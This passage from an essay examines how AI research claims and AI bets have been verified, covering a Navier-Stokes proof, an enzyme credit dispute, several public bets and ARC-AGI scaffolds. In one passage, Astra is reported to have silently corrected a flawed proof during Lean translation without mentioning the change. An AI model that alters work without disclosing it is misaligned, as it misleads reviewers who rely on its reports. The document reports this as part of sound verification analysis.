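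The agents also relied heavily on a strategy developed by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that reaches infinite speed, but the outside force in their version wasn't smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official statement of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working from the same strategy, and released AI-assisted results on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had kept drafts in Codex, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on them. OpenAI admitted that a rumor about the pair had prompted its effort, but said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work. It initially said it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from their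 use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts couldn't have influenced the system. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) pointed out that the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

### What independent checks have found

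Few people doubt OpenAI's result, but nobody seems to have fully checked its written proof. The physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper, "certainly not on the human side". On September 11, Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay doesn't consider a solution until it has been in print for at least two years, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

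In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean version doesn't match the paper. At one step, the paper controls the first m derivatives of one function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5, and its proof differs slightly. At another step, the bound and the proof method both differ.

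They used a simple example to show why this matters. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a bad proof of this, which claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The two aren't equal, because at x = 0 the first is 1 and the second is −1. When they asked Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the translation, which was a valid proof, even though the written proof was wrong.

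Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. So the Lean version remains strong evidence that the theorem is true, but mathematicians will have to check the paper separately before relying on its intermediate steps.

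The version without an outside force is less certain. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming to have solved it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that they hadn't yet released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the result.

### The 722 manuscripts and other long proofs

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

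The number is remarkable, but like a count of accepted papers, it doesn't include the failures or measure the importance of the results. Experts need time to check that each Lean statement matches its problem, and more time to judge importance. An independent group could draw 50 manuscripts at random and report how many are correct, new and interesting. If 45 passed, that would be much better evidence of the collection's quality than a few impressive examples chosen by OpenAI.

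Later claimed proofs have been even harder for people to read. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on firm mathematical foundations. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed in November that the Lean version addresses the right question. The committee published about a million lines of code, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members don't claim to fully understand.

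Also in November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released 17 million lines of Lean code, and the two organizations that develop Lean and support its main library certified the statement and the proof. Alpöge chose the approach, but he said in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* that Claude then "far outpaced me". He admitted he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

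These proofs are excellent evidence that AI can prove difficult results. They are less useful as a test of autonomy, since Alpöge steered the work, and mathematicians can't yet say how many new ideas the proofs contain. A test that also requires an explanation would need another condition. For example, a specialist who has read only the system's own account might have to teach the main argument to a colleague.

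### The enzyme dispute

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean. An experiment can confirm that a discovery is real, but not who had the idea, and this became a problem for Anthropic in September 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026) reported that Anthropic had credited Claude with helping to discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

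Claude could still have contributed something important. If the group had noticed an odd pattern and Claude worked out what the enzymes do, both deserve credit. If the group had already worked this out and told Claude, Claude mostly repeated it. The same doubt arose about Google's AI co-scientist.

The records could settle much of this. The group could show its dated notes and everything it had typed into Claude, and Anthropic could show the prompts behind its own result and whether any of the group's material had reached the model. A test of scientific discovery should prepare for such disputes before it starts. Each research group working on the question could deposit its unpublished findings in a sealed file, and the judges could later compare the system's answer with the files.

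### A first success and a faster rate

A single discovery shows that AI can do something at least once, but not that science as a whole is moving faster. AI might be solving problems that people would otherwise have solved, or adding only a few discoveries to a very large number. In August 2026, METR looked for changes in the rate of discovery by plotting public records of discoveries over several years. AI agents collected the data, so METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

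The clearest change was in software security. Reported vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rose from nine in all of 2025 to 36 in 2026 as of June 24. The number above the lowest severity level rose from two to 14, so minor flaws don't explain the whole increase. Reported vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, rose from six to 39 as of August 5.

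The evidence from mathematics was weaker. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to arXiv nearly doubled between January and July 2026, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Lists of old problems are a better measure. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025. In the next eight months or so, people and AI systems solved two more and half of a third. Even if the half counts as a full solution, mathematicians working at the old rate would solve three or more problems in eight months about 13 percent of the time.

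METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving by about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. AI companies may have made faster progress that they haven't published.

These figures predate the Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts, so the rate in mathematics may have changed a lot since. But even a large increase would be hard to interpret. Litt observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from working through entire lists of problems, so many problems on a list can be solved quickly because companies have used a lot of computing on it. The remaining problems will also tend to be harder, as Newman found with software issues. Anyone who uses such a list to measure the rate of discovery should therefore record how much computing was used on it each year, to distinguish improvements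 in AI systems from increases in computing.

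## How earlier bets and agreed thresholds were settled

A bet needs a good test and a result that both sides accept. Several public bets about AI have already ended, some of them years early, so we can compare their written terms with what people later argued about.

### Alexander, Vitor and the five pictures

In June 2022, OpenAI's new image generator DALL-E 2 made attractive pictures but often mixed up the parts of a request. If someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, the astronaut might get the lipstick. Researchers call the ability to combine such parts correctly compositionality. Scott Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems. One of his readers, Vitor, disagreed and offered to bet. He argued that DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world and that truly fixing this seemed "AI-complete", or about as hard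 as building human-level AI.

They agreed that on June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image model they could get access to. Alexander would choose the model. The prompts asked for:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
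- a 3D render of an astronaut in space with a lipstick-wearing fox in his arms
- pixel art of a farmer holding a red basketball inside a cathedral

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

These terms are fairly lenient, despite sounding strict, because they allow ten attempts per prompt. A model that drew each image correctly only 6.7 percent of the time would have an even chance of getting at least one of ten right for a given prompt, and so an even chance of meeting the bet's terms. Vitor would therefore probably lose even if image models remained very unreliable.

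Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Another Google model, PARTI, had succeeded on two prompts and got a third right in its 11th image, one over the limit. Imagen did not draw people, so Alexander had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as the farmer because he thought the change had made that prompt harder. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, giving it no credit for drawing a farmer in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

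Many readers told Alexander he had claimed victory too soon. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, then asked ten of its raters to judge the images. Nine approved the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the best llama, partly because the supposed bell looked like a globe. None thought the robot looked like a farmer or that it was in a cathedral. Surge AI also asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures, and nobody guessed that the llama had a bell on its tail. Alexander was probably a generous judge because he already knew what each picture was supposed to show.

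Surge AI concluded that only the cat prompt had clearly succeeded. Its staff called themselves AI optimists and expected Alexander to win eventually, so they had no obvious reason to rule against him. They gave the stake as $3,000, but Alexander says it was $100. He accepted the verdict and agreed to wait until 2025.

Other people had started to forecast the result, which led to a second dispute. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win by the end of 2023 to the satisfaction of Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI. The 85 forecasters gave this a 90 percent chance. In January 2024 Chen's team gave DALL-E 3 credit for the cat and the farmer, one short of the three it needed. Surge AI noted that it still couldn't put bells on tails, lipstick on foxes or keys in mouths. Some traders on other prediction markets were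 furious and insulted Chen. Their forecasts had depended on his standards as well as the technology, and he was stricter than they expected.

In December 2024, Alexander thought a newer version of Imagen had reached three out of five, though another user who ran the prompts gave it four. Alexander couldn't contact Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that on June 1, 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right, each on the first try. With a success rate of only 6.7 percent per image, the chance of five first-try successes would have been about 1 in 740,000. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

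Vitor conceded too, but he complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the models, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. In his 2025 post Alexander had written that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for humans, which is hard to reconcile with Vitor's complaint. Alexander apologized in *Open Thread 390* and said Vitor was right. Allowing robots didn't affect the final result, because 4o could draw people.

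Gary Marcus, whose ten-task bet with Brundage is still open, accepted that Alexander had won his own bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers might have trained their models on them. He asked 4o for a row of characters that included a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed on four consecutive tries. Alexander replied that 4o also succeeded on new prompts about as hard as the originals, though he had already shown it failing a harder one.

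Marcus and Alexander agreed about most of the facts. The bet was about five pictures, and neither 4o's success nor its failure with the three-headed bear could settle what "mastered" means. A small change to the terms, having Gwern write five new prompts of similar difficulty on the last day, would have dealt with the worry about training data.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven events

In April 2022 somebody argued online that there was a more than 30 percent chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Two researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, thought this much too high. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events and offered to bet that no more than one of them would happen by a deadline. Barnett later reviewed each one:

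| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run using more than 10^30 operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent | Likely if computing kept growing at its existing rate |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
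| Over 80% on the hardest APPS coding problems, with one attempt each | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than people had suggested |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near-human speed | Still probably a good prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much farther than that in a lifetime |

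Two people accepted. One bet $500 at even odds on the version ending on January 1, 2026. The other bet $1,500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500 on a version ending in 2030. At those odds, Barnett and Besiroglu would profit on average if their chance of winning was above 25 percent. Barnett took the 2030 bet even though he thought he would probably lose.

Several readers doubted that the offer tested the original claim. Anyone taking the 2030 bet needed to think that at least two of the events were more than 75 percent likely, but the claim was only that extreme danger had a 30 percent chance. Barnett answered that the events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them much more likely than AGI. Others pointed out that money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe. Bryan Caplan had solved this problem in an earlier bet with Eliezer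 Yudkowsky by paying him in advance, and Yudkowsky has to pay Caplan only if the world still exists in 2030.

Barnett and Besiroglu wrote unusually careful rules. For example, if anyone disagreed about whether a robot could do the dishes, they would email the paper's first author. But they hadn't looked closely enough at what the tests measured. Barnett had relied on descriptions of MATH as very difficult and on a best score of only 6.9 percent. After scores jumped, he downloaded the problems and found many of them simple. He also noticed that the 6.9 percent came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, so it was weak evidence of what newer models could do. One of the people who had accepted the bet suggested replacing MATH with a harder test and betting again, but Barnett didn't know of a good replacement and declined.

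Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, and Besiroglu in December, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. Barnett mostly cited where the trends were heading, so he seems to have conceded because he expected to lose, without waiting for two events to meet the written criteria. People questioned whether he had drawn the right conclusion from losing, but nobody accused him of cheating.

One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against. He refused, saying the answer depended on what people meant by AGI. If it meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047, still much later because he expected regulation, war and other obstacles to cause delays. Another reader later observed that the benchmark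 and mathematics events had all happened, but the robot and car events had not. Steve Newman had noticed the same gap between exams and real work.

### Caplan grades his own bet

Barnett had already switched to betting on AI progress by the time he conceded. In January 2023, ChatGPT got a D on one of Caplan's economics midterms, and Caplan bet Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his exams by early 2029. That March, GPT-4 got an A on a midterm. One A wasn't enough to settle the bet, but Caplan said he would probably lose it.

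Caplan graded the answers himself, and the A is more convincing because he awarded it against his own interest. Letting a bettor do the grading is normally a bad arrangement, since a less honest professor could mark more harshly or set harder exams. To prevent this, the bettors could agree on the exams in advance and have another economist grade the AI's answers mixed in with the students'.

### Wyeth concedes to Kokotajlo

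Cole Wyeth had doubted that language models could produce important new ideas. He also suspected that developers were fitting their models to benchmarks and that much of the apparent progress was an illusion. He trusted METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to expose this. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Wyeth expected the illusion to become clear before time horizons reached eight hours.

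He bet on this with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and the lead author of *AI 2027*. The threshold appears to have been a horizon of eight hours by 2027. In early 2026, METR first estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, according to a trader's comment on the Manifold market *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* A later estimate was about 12 hours. Both were far enough above eight hours that the result was not in dispute.

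Wyeth congratulated Kokotajlo and asked how to pay him. Kokotajlo told him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly and send a picture of the receipt. Neither was happy about the result, since both had hoped for slower progress.

Wyeth had expected to lose for a couple of months, but the size of the score still surprised him. He decided to work on research that would produce results sooner. He said METR's figure was not the only, or even the main, reason he changed his mind. But the bet was a good test of his view, because he had explained beforehand why progress should stop showing up in METR's measurements and roughly where.

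### Two versions of the Turing test

Bettors can also agree on a test that differs from the one the public associates with its name. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, and the total goes to the winner's chosen charity. The Long Now Foundation hosts the bet on its website.

Their rules are much stricter than Turing's 1950 proposal. Three judges each interview the computer and three humans by text, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

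In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a shorter version. Each interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of human character, interrogators chose it over the real person 73 percent of the time. Without the character, that fell to 36 percent.

This was a success by a standard close to Turing's own, but it doesn't win Kurzweil's bet. If a judge had a 5 percent chance of exposing a machine in each five minutes of conversation, the machine would go undetected in 95 percent of five-minute tests but only about 29 percent of two-hour tests (0.95^24). In two hours a judge can also return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. GPT-4.5 might have done well under the longer rules, but we can't tell from a five-minute test.

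### Quiet endings and disputes

In the bets that ended without dispute, the losers had changed their minds before the deadline. Wyeth's bet was also settled by a number from an organization that neither bettor controlled, and the result wasn't close. Alexander and Vitor's bet was harder to settle because someone had to judge details in pictures, the early results were near the threshold, and the likely winner announced the verdict himself. Both sides still accepted the result in the end, probably because the bet had a named judge and a fixed deadline.

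These three finished bets are too few to show which of these features mattered most, and several of the features appeared together. Even if half of all such bets led to serious disputes, a sample of three would include at most one serious dispute half the time.

The sample is also self-selected. These bettors wrote for overlapping online communities that admire people who bet on their beliefs and pay when they lose. People who quietly refuse to pay have little reason to write about it. Elon Musk never answered Marcus's offers, so there was nothing to settle.

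All three skeptics lost, but this doesn't show that skeptics usually lose. A skeptic who bets that something won't happen by 2030 can lose at any time before then but can't win until 2030, so nearly all bets that end early are ones the skeptic lost. Levy, for example, had to wait the full ten years to win his bet.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The agreed threshold with by far the most money at stake was in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, which tied some of Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare this too early.

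OpenAI publicly defined AGI as, roughly, a system that could do most economically valuable work as well as people or better. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence but is a poor proxy for it. A company could earn $100 billion from narrow systems that were very good at selling advertising. A general system might earn much less if competitors sold something similar at a low price. If the systems only had to be *capable* of making the profit, somebody would have to judge whether they were before the money arrived.

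In October 2025 the companies added a judge. Their joint announcement, which TechRadar quotes, said that "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement didn't define AGI or name the experts. It did reduce how much depended on their decision:

| Part of the agreement | How long it would last |
|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Until the panel verified AGI |
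| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI |

OpenAI and Microsoft (2025) both published the revenue-sharing term and said the payments would be spread over a longer period. PPC Land's summary of the agreement includes the terms for research methods and models.

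Fixed dates are a sensible precaution when people can't define a threshold. If the experts had argued for years about whether a system was AGI, Microsoft would still have lost its rights to the research methods after 2030 and kept its rights to the models through 2032. The October announcement gave no end date for revenue sharing, so it could have continued indefinitely if the panel deadlocked. Each company therefore had a strong financial interest in the verdict, and with billions at stake and shareholders to answer to, it could hardly be as good a sport as Vitor was about $100.

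The experts would also have had to choose a test of AGI, and the AGI Society found in September 2026 that researchers still hadn't agreed on one. But the companies had already amended the agreement again in April 2026 so that the payments no longer depended on technical progress. When OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that September that he thought AGI had arrived, the companies didn't need a panel to decide whether OpenAI still owed Microsoft a share of its revenue.

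## Are tests moved after they are met?

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to stop relying on their AGI threshold. In public debate, people more often accuse their opponents of moving the goalposts, which means replacing or tightening an accepted test after a machine has met it. The accusation is sometimes fair, but people also make it against skeptics who never accepted the test or who have good reason to think it was a bad one. Some of the people who announce that AGI has arrived have also changed the test, by making it easier.

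### The charge against skeptics

The accusation that tests are moved after they are met starts from the AI effect, which the writer Pamela McCorduck described in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a shorter version, that AI is whatever nobody has done yet.

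Newman, writing on Second Thoughts, describes a "Great Cycle of AI Milestones". Someone proposes a test that no mechanical method seems able to pass, and someone else writes a program that passes it. Because people understand how the program works, they decide the test didn't require intelligence after all. Then they look for another test and complain about moving goalposts.

Understanding how a machine passed a test isn't enough to justify moving the test. If neuroscientists could explain every step in how Garry Kasparov chooses a move, he would still be an intelligent player. A critic needs a more specific objection to the method, such as that it works only for chess.

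In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made fun of critics who skip this step. He called their view "Justaism" because they object that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" stochastic parrot. When a reader of his blog claimed that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, Aaronson replied that it would then only seem to change civilization.

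His serious point is that whether AI can do most human work is a separate question from whether it thinks. Someone can consistently say that a machine wrote a great novel without understanding a word of it, and she hasn't changed her test unless she once said that a great novel would prove understanding. But her view is no reason for novelists to think their jobs are safe.

Aaronson also said that people treated chess as the height of human strategy until Deep Blue won, then Go until AlphaGo won, and then asked for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had bet Ernest Davis $100 that AI would win one by 2026, and AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

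Aaronson turned this history into a prediction. He expects AI of the current kind to match or beat the best human, within years, at any game or contest with suitably objective rules, if the AI can study enough examples of play. He excludes contests built specifically to tell people from machines. He calls the prediction falsifiable, though he admits that it contains "several weasel phrases", and "a matter of years" sets no deadline. If he is right, any objective contest can serve as a test of AI progress only for a while, and the lasting disagreements will be about work such as novels and comedy, which people judge by taste.

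Some of the AI effect may have little to do with intelligence. Aaronson noticed that he never wanted to frame an AI-generated picture, however good it was, because he could get a thousand equally good ones by clicking a button. People may be less impressed by a machine's achievement because the machine can easily repeat it.

### Three things with one name

Sometimes people do drop a test they had accepted. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After Deep Blue took a game from Kasparov in 1996, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He publicly admitted that he had been wrong, rather than pretending that he had never cared about chess.

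More often, different critics had different tests from the start, and none of them has changed theirs. Marcus's tasks on films, novels, code and proofs, for example, date from his 2022 offer to Musk and never included beating people at chess or Go. An observer who thinks of "the skeptics" as one person will hear that the test is chess, then Go, then understanding a film, and conclude that this person keeps changing the test.

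The effect gets stronger as AI improves. Suppose 100 skeptics each name a different test, AI passes 20 of the tests every year, and each skeptic concedes when AI passes his. After three years, 60 of them have conceded and probably have less to say. The other 40 are still arguing, and each can truthfully say that the latest test AI passed wasn't his. In public debate, skeptics will seem to keep changing their tests, even though all 100 kept their word. It therefore helps to record who proposed each test as well as what it was.

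A test can also turn out to be a poor proxy. In 2014, the organizers of a contest claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it convinced a third of its judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Its designers had made it pose as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and ignorance. Aaronson called the chatbot silly and the claim false. Newman blames unqualified judges for most of the earlier successes, which go back to the 1960s. Anyone who had accepted fooling 30 percent of judges for five minutes as a test of thinking had good reason to reconsider.

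Like the skeptics who reject tests for this reason, OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Verified, although its own models scored well on it.

These cases can overlap. Hofstadter, for example, accepted a test but later dropped it because it had turned out to be a poor proxy. Whether such a change is reasonable depends on how much the way a system passes a test should affect what we conclude from its success.

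### How much a success should count

Suppose a critic gives a 10 percent chance that a certain system has general ability, so the odds are 1 to 9. She thinks that a system with general ability would pass her test 90 percent of the time, and one without it only 5 percent of the time. The system passes. By Bayes' rule, the odds become

(1/9) × (0.90/0.05) = 2

or 2 to 1 in favor of general ability, a probability of 67 percent.

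Then somebody works out how the system did it, and she realizes that the test was much easier than she thought. A system without general ability would have had a 60 percent chance of passing. The odds are now

(1/9) × (0.90/0.60) = 1/6

and the probability is 14 percent. She went from 10 percent to 67 and then most of the way back. Her opponents may accuse her of moving the goalposts, but if 60 percent is the right figure, so is her conclusion. She should still be slightly more impressed than she was before the test, since 14 percent is more than 10.

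She can even become suspicious of the test before anyone knows how the system passed. Suppose she was 80 percent sure of the 5 percent figure beforehand and gave a 20 percent chance to the true figure being 60 percent. The success then raises her probability of general ability to only 38 percent. It also raises her probability that the test was easy from 20 percent to 54 percent, because systems pass easy tests more often.

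The effect is larger for a more confident skeptic. If he starts by giving general ability a 1 percent chance and has the same doubts about the test, he ends up 72 percent sure that the test was easy and raises the chance of general ability to only 5 percent. Much of the AI effect could come from honest people who reason like this.

But a critic can use the same reasoning to explain away any result, since she can always choose a figure like 60 percent after seeing it. Her revision is credible only if she said beforehand what would count as a hollow success. She might list answers in the training data, a scaffold built for this one test, a method that can't work elsewhere, or a person who picked the best of many attempts. If the system passes without any of these, she has to accept the 67 percent.

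Her record also affects how much other people should trust her verdict. Suppose she would call 90 percent of hollow successes hollow, but also 80 percent of real ones. Her verdict of "hollow" multiplies the odds that a success is hollow by only about 1.1 (0.90/0.80). If written criteria reduce the 80 percent to 10 percent, her verdict multiplies those odds by 9.

Aaronson gives a good example of a criterion stated early. He imagines an AI system that writes 5,000 new songs like "Yesterday" and "Hey Jude". He expects most people to say that it has only matched the Beatles' technical skill, and that the real question is whether it would have decided to write "A Day in the Life" when nobody had written anything like it. A critic who adopts this standard today can't have invented it to belittle a song that AI writes next year. But she would still have to say how to recognize a song that original,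 since Aaronson points out that the Beatles changed the standards by which people judge music.

People can't always list their criteria in advance. *Summits and Goalposts*, by a university teacher who writes as gus1365199, describes a student who had made close friends online without meeting them. When the class discussed AI companions, the student realized for the first time that these friendships had always included an assumption that the friends would meet if one traveled near the other. The student sincerely held this criterion but had never needed to state it.

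The teacher, borrowing from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, suggests judging such a revision by whether it leads to new predictions. Ptolemy's followers kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits to explain observations they already had. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers calculated where an unseen planet should be, and an astronomer looked there and found Neptune. By this standard, a critic may add a criterion after a machine succeeds if she uses it to make a new prediction that could fail.

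This seems a sensible second chance for a critic who didn't foresee how a machine would pass the test. It would be too lenient as the only rule, because she could keep replacing failed predictions forever, so someone should also count how many times she has done it.

### ARC-AGI and its successors

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a good case because their organizers have replaced the test twice and expect to do so again. François Chollet created the first one in 2019. He had defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so he wanted puzzles that a system couldn't solve with skills it already had. The history below comes mostly from *Summits and Goalposts*, and the GPT-5.5 score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

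| Version | Released | Main abilities tested | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Working out a rule from a few examples | About 5% at first, about 80% for OpenAI's o3 in late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | Interpreting symbols, combining and applying rules | Near human level after about a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring, modeling, setting goals, planning | 0.43% for GPT-5.5, then 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra |

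The best argument against calling this goalpost-moving is that the organizers never said a high score would prove AGI. When o3 did well in December 2024, Chollet wrote that passing the first version didn't amount to AGI and that a harder version was coming. He also said that the process would stop, and AGI would have arrived, when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

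ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in OpenAI's launch announcement. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

*Summits and Goalposts* also defends the successors, including ARC-AGI-4, which doesn't exist yet. It argues that ARC-AGI-4 won't move the goalposts, because each version identifies abilities that current systems lack and provides a way to measure them. This defense was published when the leading models still scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so it wasn't a response to Astra's success.

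Some people find all this too convenient. In kibae's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online discussion of the launch, one participant argued that Astra must effectively be AGI because it had passed the most famous benchmark for measuring progress toward AGI, after the organizers had repeatedly made it harder. The benchmark's name encourages this reading because it contains "AGI".

A low score on a new version is also weaker evidence than the Neptune comparison suggests. If designers try out many kinds of puzzle and keep those that people can solve and current models can't, the low scores result from that selection. Chollet's stopping condition also leaves out how long designers must search without success before they give up.

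A forecast of how long a version will last is a better test of the designers' understanding, because they can't guarantee the answer. Another participant in kibae's thread quoted ARC-AGI's creator as saying he had expected leading models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. He had made that forecast beforehand, and when Astra took about six months, he publicly admitted that progress had been twice as fast as he expected.

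ARC Prize hasn't dropped a test it had accepted as proof of AGI. But anyone who accepted the first version as proof and now demands a fourth has changed their standard and should explain why.

### Which score counts?

Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored higher with an adapter that also preserves the rest of its reasoning and compresses long histories.

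OpenAI had complained about the official scaffold before Astra came out. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the reasoning and compressing the history had roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. No leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official scaffold, but Sol solved all six levels with both settings on.

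A commenter in the kibae thread, tedsanders, who says he helped write OpenAI's July post, defended the settings. He said that they are the defaults in ChatGPT and Codex and that nobody had tuned them to the benchmark. This is a strong argument if the question is what Astra can do for its users. A person who forgot all her reasoning after every move, except for a few notes, would also play badly.

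According to ARC Prize, the adapter run that scored 99.9 percent also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7 percent. Where both scaffolds succeeded, the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and was about 3.66 times as fast.

The standard scaffold is better for comparing models from different companies. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different scaffolds. The Next Web admitted that it had made this mistake itself. A fair comparison has to use the same row of this table:

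| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| With OpenAI's two settings | About 30%, by tedsanders's estimate | 99.9% |

Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol with the standard scaffold and perhaps 70 points higher with the other. Mistakenly comparing scores from different scaffolds exaggerates the improvement to 92 points, but Astra is far ahead of Sol with either scaffold.

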